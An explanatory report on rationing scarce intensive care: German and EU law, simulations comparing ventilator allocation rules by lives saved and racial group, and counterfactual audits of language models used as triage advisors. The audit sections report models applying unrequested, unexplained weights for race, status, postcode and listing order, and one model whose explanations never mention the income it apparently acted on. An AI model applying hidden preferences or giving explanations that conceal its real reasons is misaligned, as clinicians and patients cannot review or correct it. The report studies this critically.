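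The court also disagreed with the German Ethics Council's view that the state may not set such priorities. It held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but allows parliament to set criteria for scarce treatment. In its summary, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), the court said the law must ensure that doctors consider only the patient's short-term chance of surviving the acute illness. Read literally, this requirement would also exclude a neighbourhood point, though the case was about disability and the judges didn't discuss poverty.

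Parliament responded in December 2022 with a new section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes. Doctors could consider only current, short-term chances of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient. Two experienced intensive care doctors generally had to agree. The law also forbade taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

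The last rule limits how many lives neutral prediction can save. Suppose a patient on the last ventilator has a 20% chance of survival, a new arrival would have an 80% chance with it, and neither would survive without it. Moving the ventilator would add 0.6 expected survivors. New York's guidelines might allow the move after a reassessment, but under section 5c an advisor could recommend the new arrival only for the next free machine.

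Fourteen doctors challenged the law, and in September 2025 the Constitutional Court declared it void. The court published the decision in November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, records that section 5c was incompatible with the freedom to practise an occupation. The court's main reason was that the power to regulate triage lies with the states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court didn't decide whether the criteria were acceptable, so the ruling gives no support to ranking by life expectancy. The 2021 duty to protect disabled patients remains.

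In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed, without a vote against, that Germany needs a triage statute. According to the minutes of their meeting, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or whether federal law is necessary. An AI builder supplying German hospitals therefore has a constitutional principle to follow but no statute that spells it out. Until one passes, short-term survival is the safest target to predict.

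Some campaigners want to limit even that. The German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, published its demands in April 2026 in *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It accepts short-term survival as the test of whether intensive care could work, but wants to forbid hospitals to compare the chances of patients who pass. In the example of 20 patients and 10 ventilators, everyone would presumably pass, and the Council doesn't say how the hospital should then choose. If the hospital drew lots, it would save 1.5 fewer lives on average than if it ranked patients by their chances. The Council argues that discrimination is most likely to enter when hospitals compare chances. A hospital could reduce that risk by auditing its predictions for disabled patients, which would lose far fewer lives than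 drawing lots.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Providers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, because they need it to audit a model for each group.

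These duties support repair because they would require a provider to look for the kind of error that researchers found in SOFA. They don't require extra priority for patients whose predictions are accurate, but they don't clearly forbid it either, since a published weight for disadvantage is a policy choice and not a flaw in the data. A hospital would have to check whether national law allows such priority, and in Germany the 2021 ruling would be a serious obstacle.

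The Act's scope is also uncertain. It covers systems that infer their outputs from data, but isn't meant for software that only carries out rules written by people. A trained survival model for emergency patients would fall under it, while a program that adds up SOFA points and looks up a tier probably would not, although the two can make the same error. American law covers both, because the Section 1557 rule includes flowcharts. A system that advises on organs or care programmes may not count as emergency triage, though it could still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval.

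Providers were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements will now apply to the listed uses, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, a hospital that wants evidence of a model's accuracy for each group will have to require it in the purchase contract.

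## Simulating who gains and who loses

Even if its rule is lawful, a hospital doesn't know how many people the rule would save or who would go without a machine because of it. It can estimate both before an emergency by applying the rule to past patients whose outcomes are in its records.

### How to run a simulation

As with checking a score for errors, the best records come from a time without rationing, ideally one when the hospital was under strain. An analyst can then follow these steps:

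1. Calculate the score that the rule would have given each patient when doctors decided on ventilation.
2. Set a shortage, such as one machine for every two patients.
3. Apply the rule, drawing lots wherever it leaves patients tied.
4. Count patients as survivors if they got a machine in the simulation and left hospital alive in real life. Count everyone else as dead.
5. Repeat the process many times and take the average, since the lots fall differently each time.
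6. Do the same with a plain lottery, and compare the survivors in each group.

The lottery is a useful baseline because it shows what the hospital would achieve if it knew nothing about its patients.

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated ventilator rationing using 3,707 admissions of adults on ventilators at three hospitals in and around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. They drew 20 patients at a time, sorted them into ten random pairs, and gave each pair's single ventilator to the patient the allocation rule ranked higher.

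Comparing patients in pairs makes a rule look less effective than ranking everyone together. In the example with 20 patients and 10 ventilators, choosing the patient more likely to survive from each of ten random pairs saves 7.3 people on average instead of 8.0, because in some pairs both patients have only a 50% chance of survival. A real hospital would probably save between 7.3 and 8.0, since patients arrive over days and compete only with others who need a ventilator at the time.

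In their 2026 paper, Walsh and colleagues criticise designs that sample small groups of patients and treat them as if they had all arrived at once. Their simulation replays a real surge day by day. Rationing starts when patients fill 95% of the ventilators the health system owned before the pandemic, and the program reassesses patients on each strategy's schedule. It covers eight strategies, including Pittsburgh's rule with the neighbourhood point. The paper describes the method and leaves the survival results for a later publication.

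The analyst must also turn a written rule into code, and small choices can change the result. Maryland's rule lowers the priority of patients likely to die within a year from another illness. Hospital records don't state this directly, so Herington and colleagues used a high score on an index of chronic illness instead. In their preprint, Colorado's rule saved 14.7 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, but the published figure is 26.3. The published version describes Colorado's illness index as including age, which the preprint doesn't mention. A hospital should therefore simulate the exact code it plans to run.

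### When refused patients might live

In some places, it is reasonable to assume that every patient refused a ventilator would die. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* defends this assumption for six Boston-area hospitals in spring 2020, because doctors there put patients on ventilators only after other breathing support had failed. Where doctors ventilate patients early as a precaution, some of those refused would recover without a ventilator.

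*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) uses records of 807 COVID-19 patients in the Bronx and replaces the assumption with an adjustable probability, *p*. A patient refused a ventilator dies with probability *p* and otherwise has the same outcome as with one. Doctors who worked on the study thought a *p* of 0.90 to 0.95 was realistic.

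Suppose *T* patients would survive if everyone had a machine, and *G* of them get one. The expected number of survivors is then:

*G* + (1 − *p*)(*T* − *G*) = *pG* + (1 − *p*)*T*

The last term is the same for every rule, so lowering *p* shrinks the gaps between rules without changing their order. In the 20-patient example, *T* is 13. With *p* at 0.9, ranking saves 8.5 people and the lottery about 7.2, so the gap between them falls from 1.5 people to 1.35.

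The usual sensitivity check varies the assumed death rate among refused patients, but applying a single rate to everyone can't change which rule saves the most people. Walsh and colleagues plan to test death rates of 70% and 90% among refused patients who survived in real life. Bhavani, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19*, assumed that 10% of refused patients would survive and found that their results held.

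The order can change if some patients manage without a ventilator better than others. Suppose patients with an 80% chance of survival on a ventilator would have a 40% chance without one, while patients with a 50% chance on a ventilator would have no chance without one. Ranking by chance on a ventilator still saves 8.0 people. Giving all ten ventilators to the patients with a 50% chance saves 9.0, and six of those ventilators go to the worse-off area. To test the assumption, an analyst should therefore vary the death rate without a ventilator by type of patient.

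The assumption that refusal is immediately fatal matters even more if someone trains an advisor inside the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained this way by trial and error. The program gained a point for each patient who left hospital alive after ventilation and lost a point for each who died or went without a machine. In simulation, it saved more patients than existing severity-based rules. But when every refusal carries the same penalty, training does not teach the program who could recover without a ventilator. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which refusal is not immediately fatal, and anyone training an advisor this way should do the same.

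### How many lives the choice of rule affects

In Rochester, 72.6% of patients survived when everyone had a ventilator. With half as many machines, a lottery would save half of those survivors, or 363 of every 1,000 patients. The table shows how many more patients each rule saved than the lottery in the simulation by Herington and colleagues, overall and for every 1,000 patients in each racial group.

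| Rule | Total survivors per 1,000 | Extra survivors, all patients | Extra, Black patients | Extra, Hispanic patients | Extra, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest ten-year age band first | 392 | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado: SOFA bands, chronic illness and age | 389 | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Raw SOFA score | 380 | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York's SOFA bands | 376 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
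| Maryland: SOFA bands and fatal illness | 371 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

These gains are modest. An advisor that knew exactly who would live could have saved about 462 people under the paired design, 99 more than the lottery. Age bands achieved less than a third of that gain, and New York's bands achieved about an eighth.

New York's bands did poorly mainly because they are wide. About 86% of the Rochester patients scored 7 or less, which put them in the top tier, so roughly three in four pairs of patients were tied and went to a lottery. Using the raw score broke many of those ties and saved 3.5 more people per thousand. The choice of rule mattered less in a milder shortage. With nine machines for every ten patients, age bands saved only 5 more people per thousand than a lottery.

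The gap between ranking and a lottery is much larger in the 20-patient example, at 1.5 survivors, or 75 per thousand patients. That example assumes perfect forecasts and two groups with very different chances of survival. With a crude score like New York's, choosing a lottery for fairness would save about 13 fewer lives per thousand patients, which is still 131 more deaths among 10,000. The more accurate a hospital's AI advisor is, the more lives are lost by departing from its ranking.

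### Which groups gain

Age bands saved the most Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester because those patients were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for White patients. Under age bands, 46.6% of White patients got a machine, compared with 50% in a lottery. Slightly more White patients survived than in a lottery, though, because the machines went to younger White patients with better chances of survival.

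An advisor judged by how it distributes ventilators can therefore look unfair even when every group does better. Li and colleagues trained a program with a penalty that grew as the racial mix of patients on ventilators diverged from that of arriving patients. Allocating by age band in Rochester would have incurred that penalty, although all three groups had more survivors than under a lottery.

Under every rule except the lottery and New York's bands, White patients gained significantly less than both Black and Hispanic patients. Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's bands for the sake of equality would be "levelling down", because it would deprive Black and Hispanic patients of large gains and benefit White patients little. This is only partly right. Scaled to the 3,707 admissions, switching from New York's bands to age bands would save about 70 more Black and Hispanic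 patients but about 25 fewer White patients. The charge fits better when the alternative is the raw SOFA score, which would save about 20 more Black and Hispanic patients than New York's bands and about three fewer White patients.

Herington and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times, and their error ranges describe how much the average varies between runs. More runs would narrow the ranges without adding any patients, so a "significant" difference may not hold for another group of patients. Only 152 of the admissions were of Hispanic patients, so the gain of 144 per thousand represents about 22 people, and another year's patients could give a noticeably different figure.

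Bhavani and colleagues found nearly the opposite racial pattern in the Chicago area. They simulated the same shortage for 998 ventilated COVID-19 patients. Under a rule based on SOFA bands, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with 33% of all patients. In a lottery, survival did not differ significantly by race. Giving priority to the youngest again saved the most people, 34.7% compared with 31.1% in the lottery, and Black patients survived at about the average rate.

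The results diverged partly because the patients differed. In Chicago, Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for White patients, and more than twice the rate of severe chronic illness. In Rochester, Black patients had slightly lower scores than White patients. The studies also measured SOFA at different times. Herington and colleagues used scores from the 24 hours before patients went on a ventilator, while Bhavani and colleagues used the highest score in the first 24 hours of intensive care. In the Bronx records, the average score rose from 3.7 when patients went on a ventilator to 6.3 two days later. A score recorded after the decision may partly reflect the effects of treatment and the course of the illness, which a triage team wouldn't know when deciding.

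Comparing outcomes by race can also hide who loses most. Under the youngest-first rule in Chicago, 76% of patients under 40 survived, compared with 40% in a lottery. Among patients aged 80 or over, survival fell from 24% to 2.6%. If an advisor adopted this rule because it narrowed racial gaps, almost everyone in that age group would die, including Black patients.

The severity of the shortage can change who benefits too. *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients* (Molina, Cash and colleagues, 2021) tested three official rules on the 211 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital on its busiest day in April 2020. Hispanic patients had the fewest chronic illnesses. With 50 beds, all three rules gave them better odds of a bed than other patients, but with 100 beds, only a revised Massachusetts rule did. The study did not estimate survival, so its results can't show how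 many lives each rule would have saved.

### A gap of six patients in Boston

In the study of six Boston-area hospitals, 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). At the other patients' rate, about six Black patients would have been in that group. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the difference between Black and White patients was not significant. COVID-19 was more common among Black patients (72%) than White patients (32%), and among patients with COVID-19, priority didn't differ by race.

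The researchers then simulated shortages for the 244 patients on ventilators. They called a death "excess" if a patient who had survived in real life was not given a ventilator in the simulation.

| Ventilators short | Excess deaths using the score | Excess deaths in a lottery | Black patients lost using the score | Other patients lost using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 76 | 88 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 58 of 203 (29%) |
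| 30 | 8 | 23 | 2 of 41 (5%) | 6 of 203 (3%) |

Critics of the score can draw their strongest figure from the severe shortage, in which Black patients who could have lived were much more likely to go without. But more patients died overall under the lottery, and it did not consistently help any racial group. Tests of the score's calibration found no clear error for Black or White patients, but the groups were too small to rule one out, so the study doesn't show whether the score needs correcting.

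The simulation also leaves out how long patients need a ventilator. Black patients spent a median of 15 days on one, compared with 8 for White patients. In a long shortage, a rule that maximised lives saved would divide each patient's benefit by the days needed, which could lower Black patients' priority further. A hospital that adds ventilator time to its advisor should simulate that change separately.

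### How much the neighbourhood point moves

In *Evaluating Approaches to Improve Equity in Critical Care Resource Allocation* (2021), Ross-Driscoll, Esper and colleagues tested two of the changes that panels made to improve equity. They scored 3,246 Black and White intensive care patients at four Atlanta hospitals between September 2020 and January 2021. The original rule added points for a high SOFA score and for an illness likely to kill the patient within one or five years. The table shows how many patients each change moved into the higher-priority group when the cut-off was 3 points.

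| Change to the rule | Black patients moved up | White patients moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Take a point off for a deprived neighbourhood | 49 (2.8%) | 16 (1.1%) |
| Ignore expected death within five years | 236 (13.6%) | 197 (13.0%) |

The neighbourhood point favoured Black patients but moved only 65 people, or 2% of the total. Ignoring five-year survival moved more than six times as many, but in almost equal proportions, so it hardly changed the racial balance. Under every version of the rule and at every cut-off, the gap between Black and White patients was at most 2.2 percentage points and not significant. At cut-offs of 3 or more, White patients were already slightly more likely to miss out.

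Ross-Driscoll and colleagues did not count survivors, but we can make a rough estimate. If each of the 65 patients took a machine from someone whose chance of survival was 10 to 25 percentage points higher, the point would lead to between 7 and 16 more deaths, or 2 to 5 per thousand patients. In Rochester, the difference between New York's bands and age bands was 16 per thousand, so an opponent of the point who accepts a crude severity score is worrying about the smaller loss. But the point would also have left most disadvantaged patients where they were, which its supporters have to accept.

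The study has gaps that could hide a larger effect. Doctors had not recorded their estimate of long-term survival for 36.6% of patients, and Ross-Driscoll and colleagues couldn't include tiebreakers such as age or essential work. The effect could also be larger in places where race and neighbourhood deprivation overlap more. In Atlanta, trying different weights for the neighbourhood index made no significant difference.

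### Taking ventilators away

The Rochester and Chicago simulations stop once a patient gets a ventilator, but most official rules allow doctors to take it away later. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) included these reassessments in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, which modeled a health system with 250 usable ventilators in spring 2020. Rationing would have lasted 15 days and affected 674 patients. About 164 of them would have lost a ventilator or never received one, and nearly 95% of these 164 would have lost it at a reassessment.

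New York's rule would have moved machines to patients with worse chances of survival. Among patients who would have lost or been refused a machine, 44.4% survived in real life with continued treatment, compared with 34.8% of those who would have received the reallocated machines. Doctors would have taken machines from about 154 patients, 71 of whom would have lived with continued treatment, and given them to 154 others, 53 of whom lived. The rule was meant to save the most lives, but it would have caused a net loss of about 18. The difference in survival could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), but nothing suggests that reallocating the machines would have helped.

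This happened because the lowest tier mixed very different patients. Nearly half of those who lost a machine had been on it for at least a week and had moderate scores, or low scores that were not improving. About 61% of this group survived, but the rule put them in the same tier as patients who were close to death and chose among the whole tier at random. Walsh and colleagues split the tier by current SOFA score and reran the simulation.

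| | New York's rule | With the lowest tier split |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who lost or were refused a machine | 164 | 188 |
| Share of them who would have survived | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Would-be survivors among them | 73 | 47 |

The revised rule turned away 24 more people overall, but about 25 fewer of those who would have lived. This supports neutral prediction, because a finer ranking saved lives without new data. Neither version appeared to widen racial disparities.

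That last finding is weak evidence of fairness. The records lacked race data for 32% of the patients, and only 82 of the 674 were Black. White patients also tended to go on ventilators earlier in the surge than Hispanic patients or those of unknown race, and the study wasn't designed to find out why.

Missing measurements also distorted the scores. The simulation counted any missing part of the SOFA score as normal, which is common practice in hospitals. About 31% of the patients the rule put in the top tier on the day of ventilation lacked at least three of the six parts. Only 20% of these patients survived, about the same as in the bottom tier. An AI advisor connected to hospital records would make the same mistake unless its builder treated missing data as unknown.

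### People missing from the records

Hospital records leave out everyone who needed intensive care but never reached it. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts need a ventilator. In the east district 90 of them reach intensive care, and in the west district only 60 do. The hospital has 75 ventilators and allocates them by lottery, and 80% of the patients who get one survive.

| District | Needed a ventilator | Reached intensive care | Got a machine | Survived |
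|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100 | 90 | 45 | 36 |
| West | 100 | 60 | 30 | 24 |

An analyst with only the hospital's records would see that half the patients from each district got a machine and that 40% of each group survived. But among all the people who needed a machine, 12 more died in the west than in the east.

The missing people can also make a rule look better for a disadvantaged group than it is. If the sickest people in the west die at home, those who reach hospital will be healthier than the west's patients as a whole, and a severity score may appear to favour the district. Something similar may have happened in Rochester, where Herington and colleagues suspect that Black and Hispanic patients in poorer circumstances were more likely to go to a second large hospital system. The Boston-area hospitals were also not the region's main safety-net system, so their records may be missing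 many of the patients a correction for disadvantage is meant to help.

A hospital can reduce the problem by pooling records with neighbouring hospitals, as Herington and colleagues hope to do across their region. It could also compare its admissions with ambulance records and death certificates from the same neighbourhoods. If many residents of one district die without reaching intensive care, changing how the unit ranks patients cannot save them.

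## Testing how a language model allocates

A hospital can simulate Pittsburgh's rule because the university publishes the points. When a language model chooses between two patients for one place, nobody has written down how much poverty, race or age counts. The model may still consistently favour or penalise disadvantaged patients, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Where an unrequested weight comes from

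Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then adjust it in a stage called post-training to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) explain why these stages could have opposite effects. Hospitals have often given faster or better care to donors, celebrities and friends of the management, and a model trained on writing about that world might favor the same people. Post-training that discourages discrimination might instead lead the model to give lower priority to anyone who seems privileged.

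The task also leaves room for a hidden weight. If two patients have the same clinical prospects and the model must choose one, something else has to decide the answer. It could be a patient's race or job, or which patient came first in the prompt.

### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit changes one personal detail in a case, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the recommendation changes. If the detail has no bearing on the outcome the hospital cares about, a consistent change in the recommendation shows that the model gives weight to that detail.

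The auditor also has to swap the order of the patients. Suppose Nadia lives in a poor district and Owen in a rich one, and both have a 60% chance of benefiting from the last place in a programme. The auditor asks the model 100 times in each order. It picks Nadia 90 times when she is listed first and 40 times when Owen is. An auditor who ran only the first version would report a huge preference for Nadia, and one who ran only the second would report a preference for Owen. Averaged over both orders, the model picks Nadia 65% of the time, 15 points above an even split, so it does favour her. But it picks whoever is listed first 75% of the time, so the order has a larger effect than which patient it is.

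### 30,618 choices by a GPT-5 model

On 8 October 2025, Gandhi and Balas ran an audit of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model. They wrote seven scenarios, none involving a ventilator, in which two patients competed for one resource, such as a place in a complex care team, a quick specialist appointment or a grant for rehabilitation equipment. They described each patient by age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to hospital leaders, public profile and donations. Every combination of these details made 8,748 profiles, which they paired off in each scenario to get 30,618 choices.

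The prompt stated that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had to pick one and give each a priority score from 0 to 100. Most pairs differed in several details, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each. The table shows how often the model would pick one patient over another who differed in only one detail, averaged over both orders of presentation.

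| Patient | Compared with | Model picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Non-binary | Man | 60.0% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 53.8% |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | 33.9% |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 32.0% |
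| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% |

The model chose the first-listed patient 76.6% of the time overall, and between 61% and 87% of the time depending on the scenario. This order effect explains why the study's odds ratios look larger than its percentages. A Black patient's odds of selection were about 8 times a White patient's, which would raise an even chance to 89% if nothing else mattered. The model actually chose the Black patient 66% of the time because the order of the patients so often decided the outcome.

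The order of candidates can also make a model look fair when it isn't weighing anything. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation*, asked three models to assign one of two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman, to a home visit. On technical and teaching tasks, the models picked Candidate A in all 288 cases, although they had given both nurses the same score in 285 of them. They picked men exactly half the time only because the researchers had listed the man first in half the prompts. The example answer in the prompt was also "A", so the order, the label or the example could have caused the pattern. If a hospital's software listed patients by time of arrival, a model that always picked the first one would apply first come, first served, even if nobody had chosen that rule.

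The GPT-5 model was fairly consistent. When Gandhi and Balas repeated identical prompts, it gave its most common answer 92.9% of the time, and in 95.1% of comparisons the patient it picked also had the higher score. The scores varied more than the choices, typically by about a fifth of their average. They showed the same weighting as the choices, with an Indigenous patient scoring about 17 points higher than an equivalent White one. Gandhi and Balas worry that clinicians will mistake such scores for objective measures of urgency.

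The design probably exaggerates what would happen in a hospital. The model couldn't call the patients equal, suggest a lottery or refer the case to a person, so personal details could act as tiebreakers. Each patient was described in a few lines of text, without the uncertainty and gaps of real records. The results also come from only one model, tested on one day.

### Bias or unannounced equity

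Someone who favours neutral prediction will see the whole table as bias, because the prompt had ruled out every clinical reason to prefer one patient. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may find parts of it defensible, because the model favoured groups that have suffered discrimination and disfavoured chief executives and donors, who usually have an advantage in getting care. Gandhi and Balas accept that some of these preferences could be justified under some ethical frameworks. Since the patients stood to benefit equally, the preferences also did not reduce the expected benefit.

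The details fit the second reading less well. The model chose an hourly worker over an unemployed patient slightly more often than the reverse, which is odd for a model that corrects for disadvantage. It favoured a 60-year-old over a 90-year-old but barely distinguished a 60-year-old from a 30-year-old, so it wasn't giving priority to people who have lived fewer years. It penalised surgeons less than bankers and lawyers. Race affected its choices more than any other detail, and it is also the detail American law leaves hospitals least free to use.

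The model penalised high-status jobs most when the resource was financial help from the hospital's foundation, but this may reflect an assumption about financial need rather than bias against those jobs. The prompt said that clinical need was equal but did not mention money, and a banker probably needs a grant less than a cleaner does. An auditor who wants to control for need has to control for the kind of need the resource is meant to meet.

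Gandhi and Balas's main objection, which holds whichever reading is right, is that the weighting was implicit and unexplained. Nobody had specified it, so nobody could review it or answer for it. They also could not tell whether it came from the training text, from post-training or from how the model interpreted the prompt. This objection should matter even to people who like the results. A family can look up Pittsburgh's neighbourhood point and challenge an error in it, but they can't challenge a preference no one knows about. A preference nobody intended can also change with the next update, in either direction.

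A hidden weight can also combine with a published one. Suppose a language model multiplies the scores of patients from the worse-off area by 1.3, and the hospital, unaware of this, applies a weight of 1.25 for disadvantage. In the example of 20 patients and 10 ventilators, neither weight would change the result alone, because the ranking changes only when the weight passes 1.6. Multiplied together they come to 1.625, so all ten ventilators would go to the worse-off area, and expected survivors would fall from 8.0 to 6.2.

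### Audits with different results

Other audits don't show a general tilt towards disadvantaged patients. In 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social description. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that this sometimes changed the models' decisions. Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often got recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, while high-income patients more often got advanced scans. The extra recommendations don't always benefit patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure harms them and an unneeded psychiatric referral can insult them.

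*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found part of the pattern reversed. It used 100 invented cases of dizziness, and some marginalised groups got fewer mental health referrals. A single model can also favour one disadvantaged group and disfavour another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication.

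The clearest evidence of harm to disadvantaged patients concerns homelessness and stigmatized illness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an emergency triage audit that compared recommendations with patient outcomes. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but mentions of race, language and insurance did not. A hospital that audited only for race could therefore approve a model that moves homeless patients down the queue.

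*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied how sex and race together affect models' urgency ratings. The study took real emergency patients from a public dataset and made 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups, with the same symptoms and vital signs. Seven models rated the resulting 2,280 cases from 1, the most urgent, to 5. GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent on average (2.38) than White men (3.05), while the larger GPT-4o gave American Indian patients the least urgent ratings of any group. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, showed no significant differences by race or sex.

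Prompting the models to reason step by step narrowed most of the gaps. For GPT-4o mini, the difference between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from 0.66 of a level to 0.22. But in Lee and colleagues' separate test of accuracy on American hospital records, the same kind of prompting lowered agreement with the triage nurses' ratings from 57% to 51%. The nurses make mistakes too, so the drop doesn't prove that the models' ratings got worse. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a prompt that reduces bias will preserve accuracy, and should measure both.

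### A postcode that changes the recommendation

Wong (2026) tested socioeconomic disadvantage, the kind that most triage adjustments use, in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*. Three models got the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Only a sentence about the patient's circumstances changed. The models had to rate severity and recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

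All three models sent patients to the emergency room more often when the sentence suggested poverty. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 23% of the time for a patient from one of the nicer postcodes and 73% of the time for one in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 63% of the time for a patient with private insurance through a job in finance and 100% of the time for an uninsured one. GPT-5.4-mini varied only between 87% and 100%, a difference too small to be sure about with 30 answers per version.

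When an American ZIP code was the only clue to a patient's income, Gemini recommended the emergency room for 75.1% of patients from low-income areas and 63.7% of those from high-income areas. Its rate was higher for low-income areas in all six cities. The other two models showed no reliable difference. An audit that stated poverty outright would have found an effect in every model, but it would not have shown that Gemini also inferred poverty from an address.

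Gemini's severity ratings stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 whether it sent 23% or 73% of patients to the emergency room. In the terms used for triage scores, the prediction stayed the same and the model adjusted for disadvantage afterwards. None of the 2,100 explanations it gave for cases with ZIP codes mentioned income, cost or location, so reading them would not have revealed the adjustment.

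There is a sensible case for the adjustment, which Wong takes seriously. A patient without insurance may never get the specialist appointment, while American emergency rooms have to treat people who can't pay. But a ZIP code describes an area, not a patient's access to care, and a clinician who inferred one from the other could say so and be corrected. The symptoms also called for urgent assessment whoever had them, so the adjustment partly consisted of giving rich patients worse care than they needed, which put those Gemini sent elsewhere at risk.

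Telling the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address removed Claude's difference and cut Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points, but widened that gap in one of the six cities. A hospital that wants neutral predictions therefore can't rely on this instruction alone.

### When the model can leave it to chance

In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely tossed a coin between two patients, even when allowed to. They also chose more firmly than people, who picked against the majority's favourite 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. For several models, one fact overrode all others. Two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always preferred the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. In the allocation formula, this is like giving that fact a weight so large that no difference in expected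 benefit could outweigh it.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When a coin toss was among the options, training raised the share of people's choices that the best model, Qwen3-14B, predicted from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a simple statistical model that a person can read, did almost as well, at 64%. Most of the language models' coin tosses were in cases where the people had not chosen one. If a hospital wants its advisor to follow public judgements, the decision tree does about as well and lets everyone see the weights.

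*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a newer study by three of the same researchers, found the opposite tendency. Its scenario had one kidney and two patients, the first of whom had damaged their own health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the other patient. The 12 models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly chose at random. Models that reason at length before answering gave the kidney to the other patient 9.4% of the time, and the rest did so 24.7% of the time. The models held the first patient as responsible for the harmful behaviour as people did, but rated it more unfair to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney (5.6 on a 7-point scale, against 3.9 for people).

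Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option did not explain the difference from the kidney study. They attribute the random choices to their scenario, in which the two patients differed only in one fact that the models would not use to choose between them. Most of their models were also newer than those in the kidney study. Either way, a forced choice between similar patients, like the one in the GPT-5 audit, may reveal a preference that the same model would never act on if it could draw lots. A hospital should test the question in the form it will use.

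The models in this study did adjust for one kind of disadvantage. They treated patients as much less blameworthy if the patients had no way of learning about the risks, while people's answers hardly changed. Among models that don't reason at length, the share of kidneys going to the blameless patient fell from 37.4% when the other patient had known the risks to 12.6% when that patient could not have known them. Hosseini and colleagues note that health information is unequally available, so this adjustment favours people from poorly informed communities. A luck egalitarian would approve, though again nobody had asked the models to make it.

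### Who decides, and how the question is put

Zhao and colleagues found a preference for justice over other medical values across 11 models, but that result is also ambiguous. They coded a choice as "equal shares" when it reflected doubts about whether one patient's very expensive treatment, at $2 million a year for example, took too much of a limited budget. The models' preference for equal shares over need may therefore be a reluctance to spend heavily on one very sick person, which would not satisfy someone who wants an advisor to help the worst-off.

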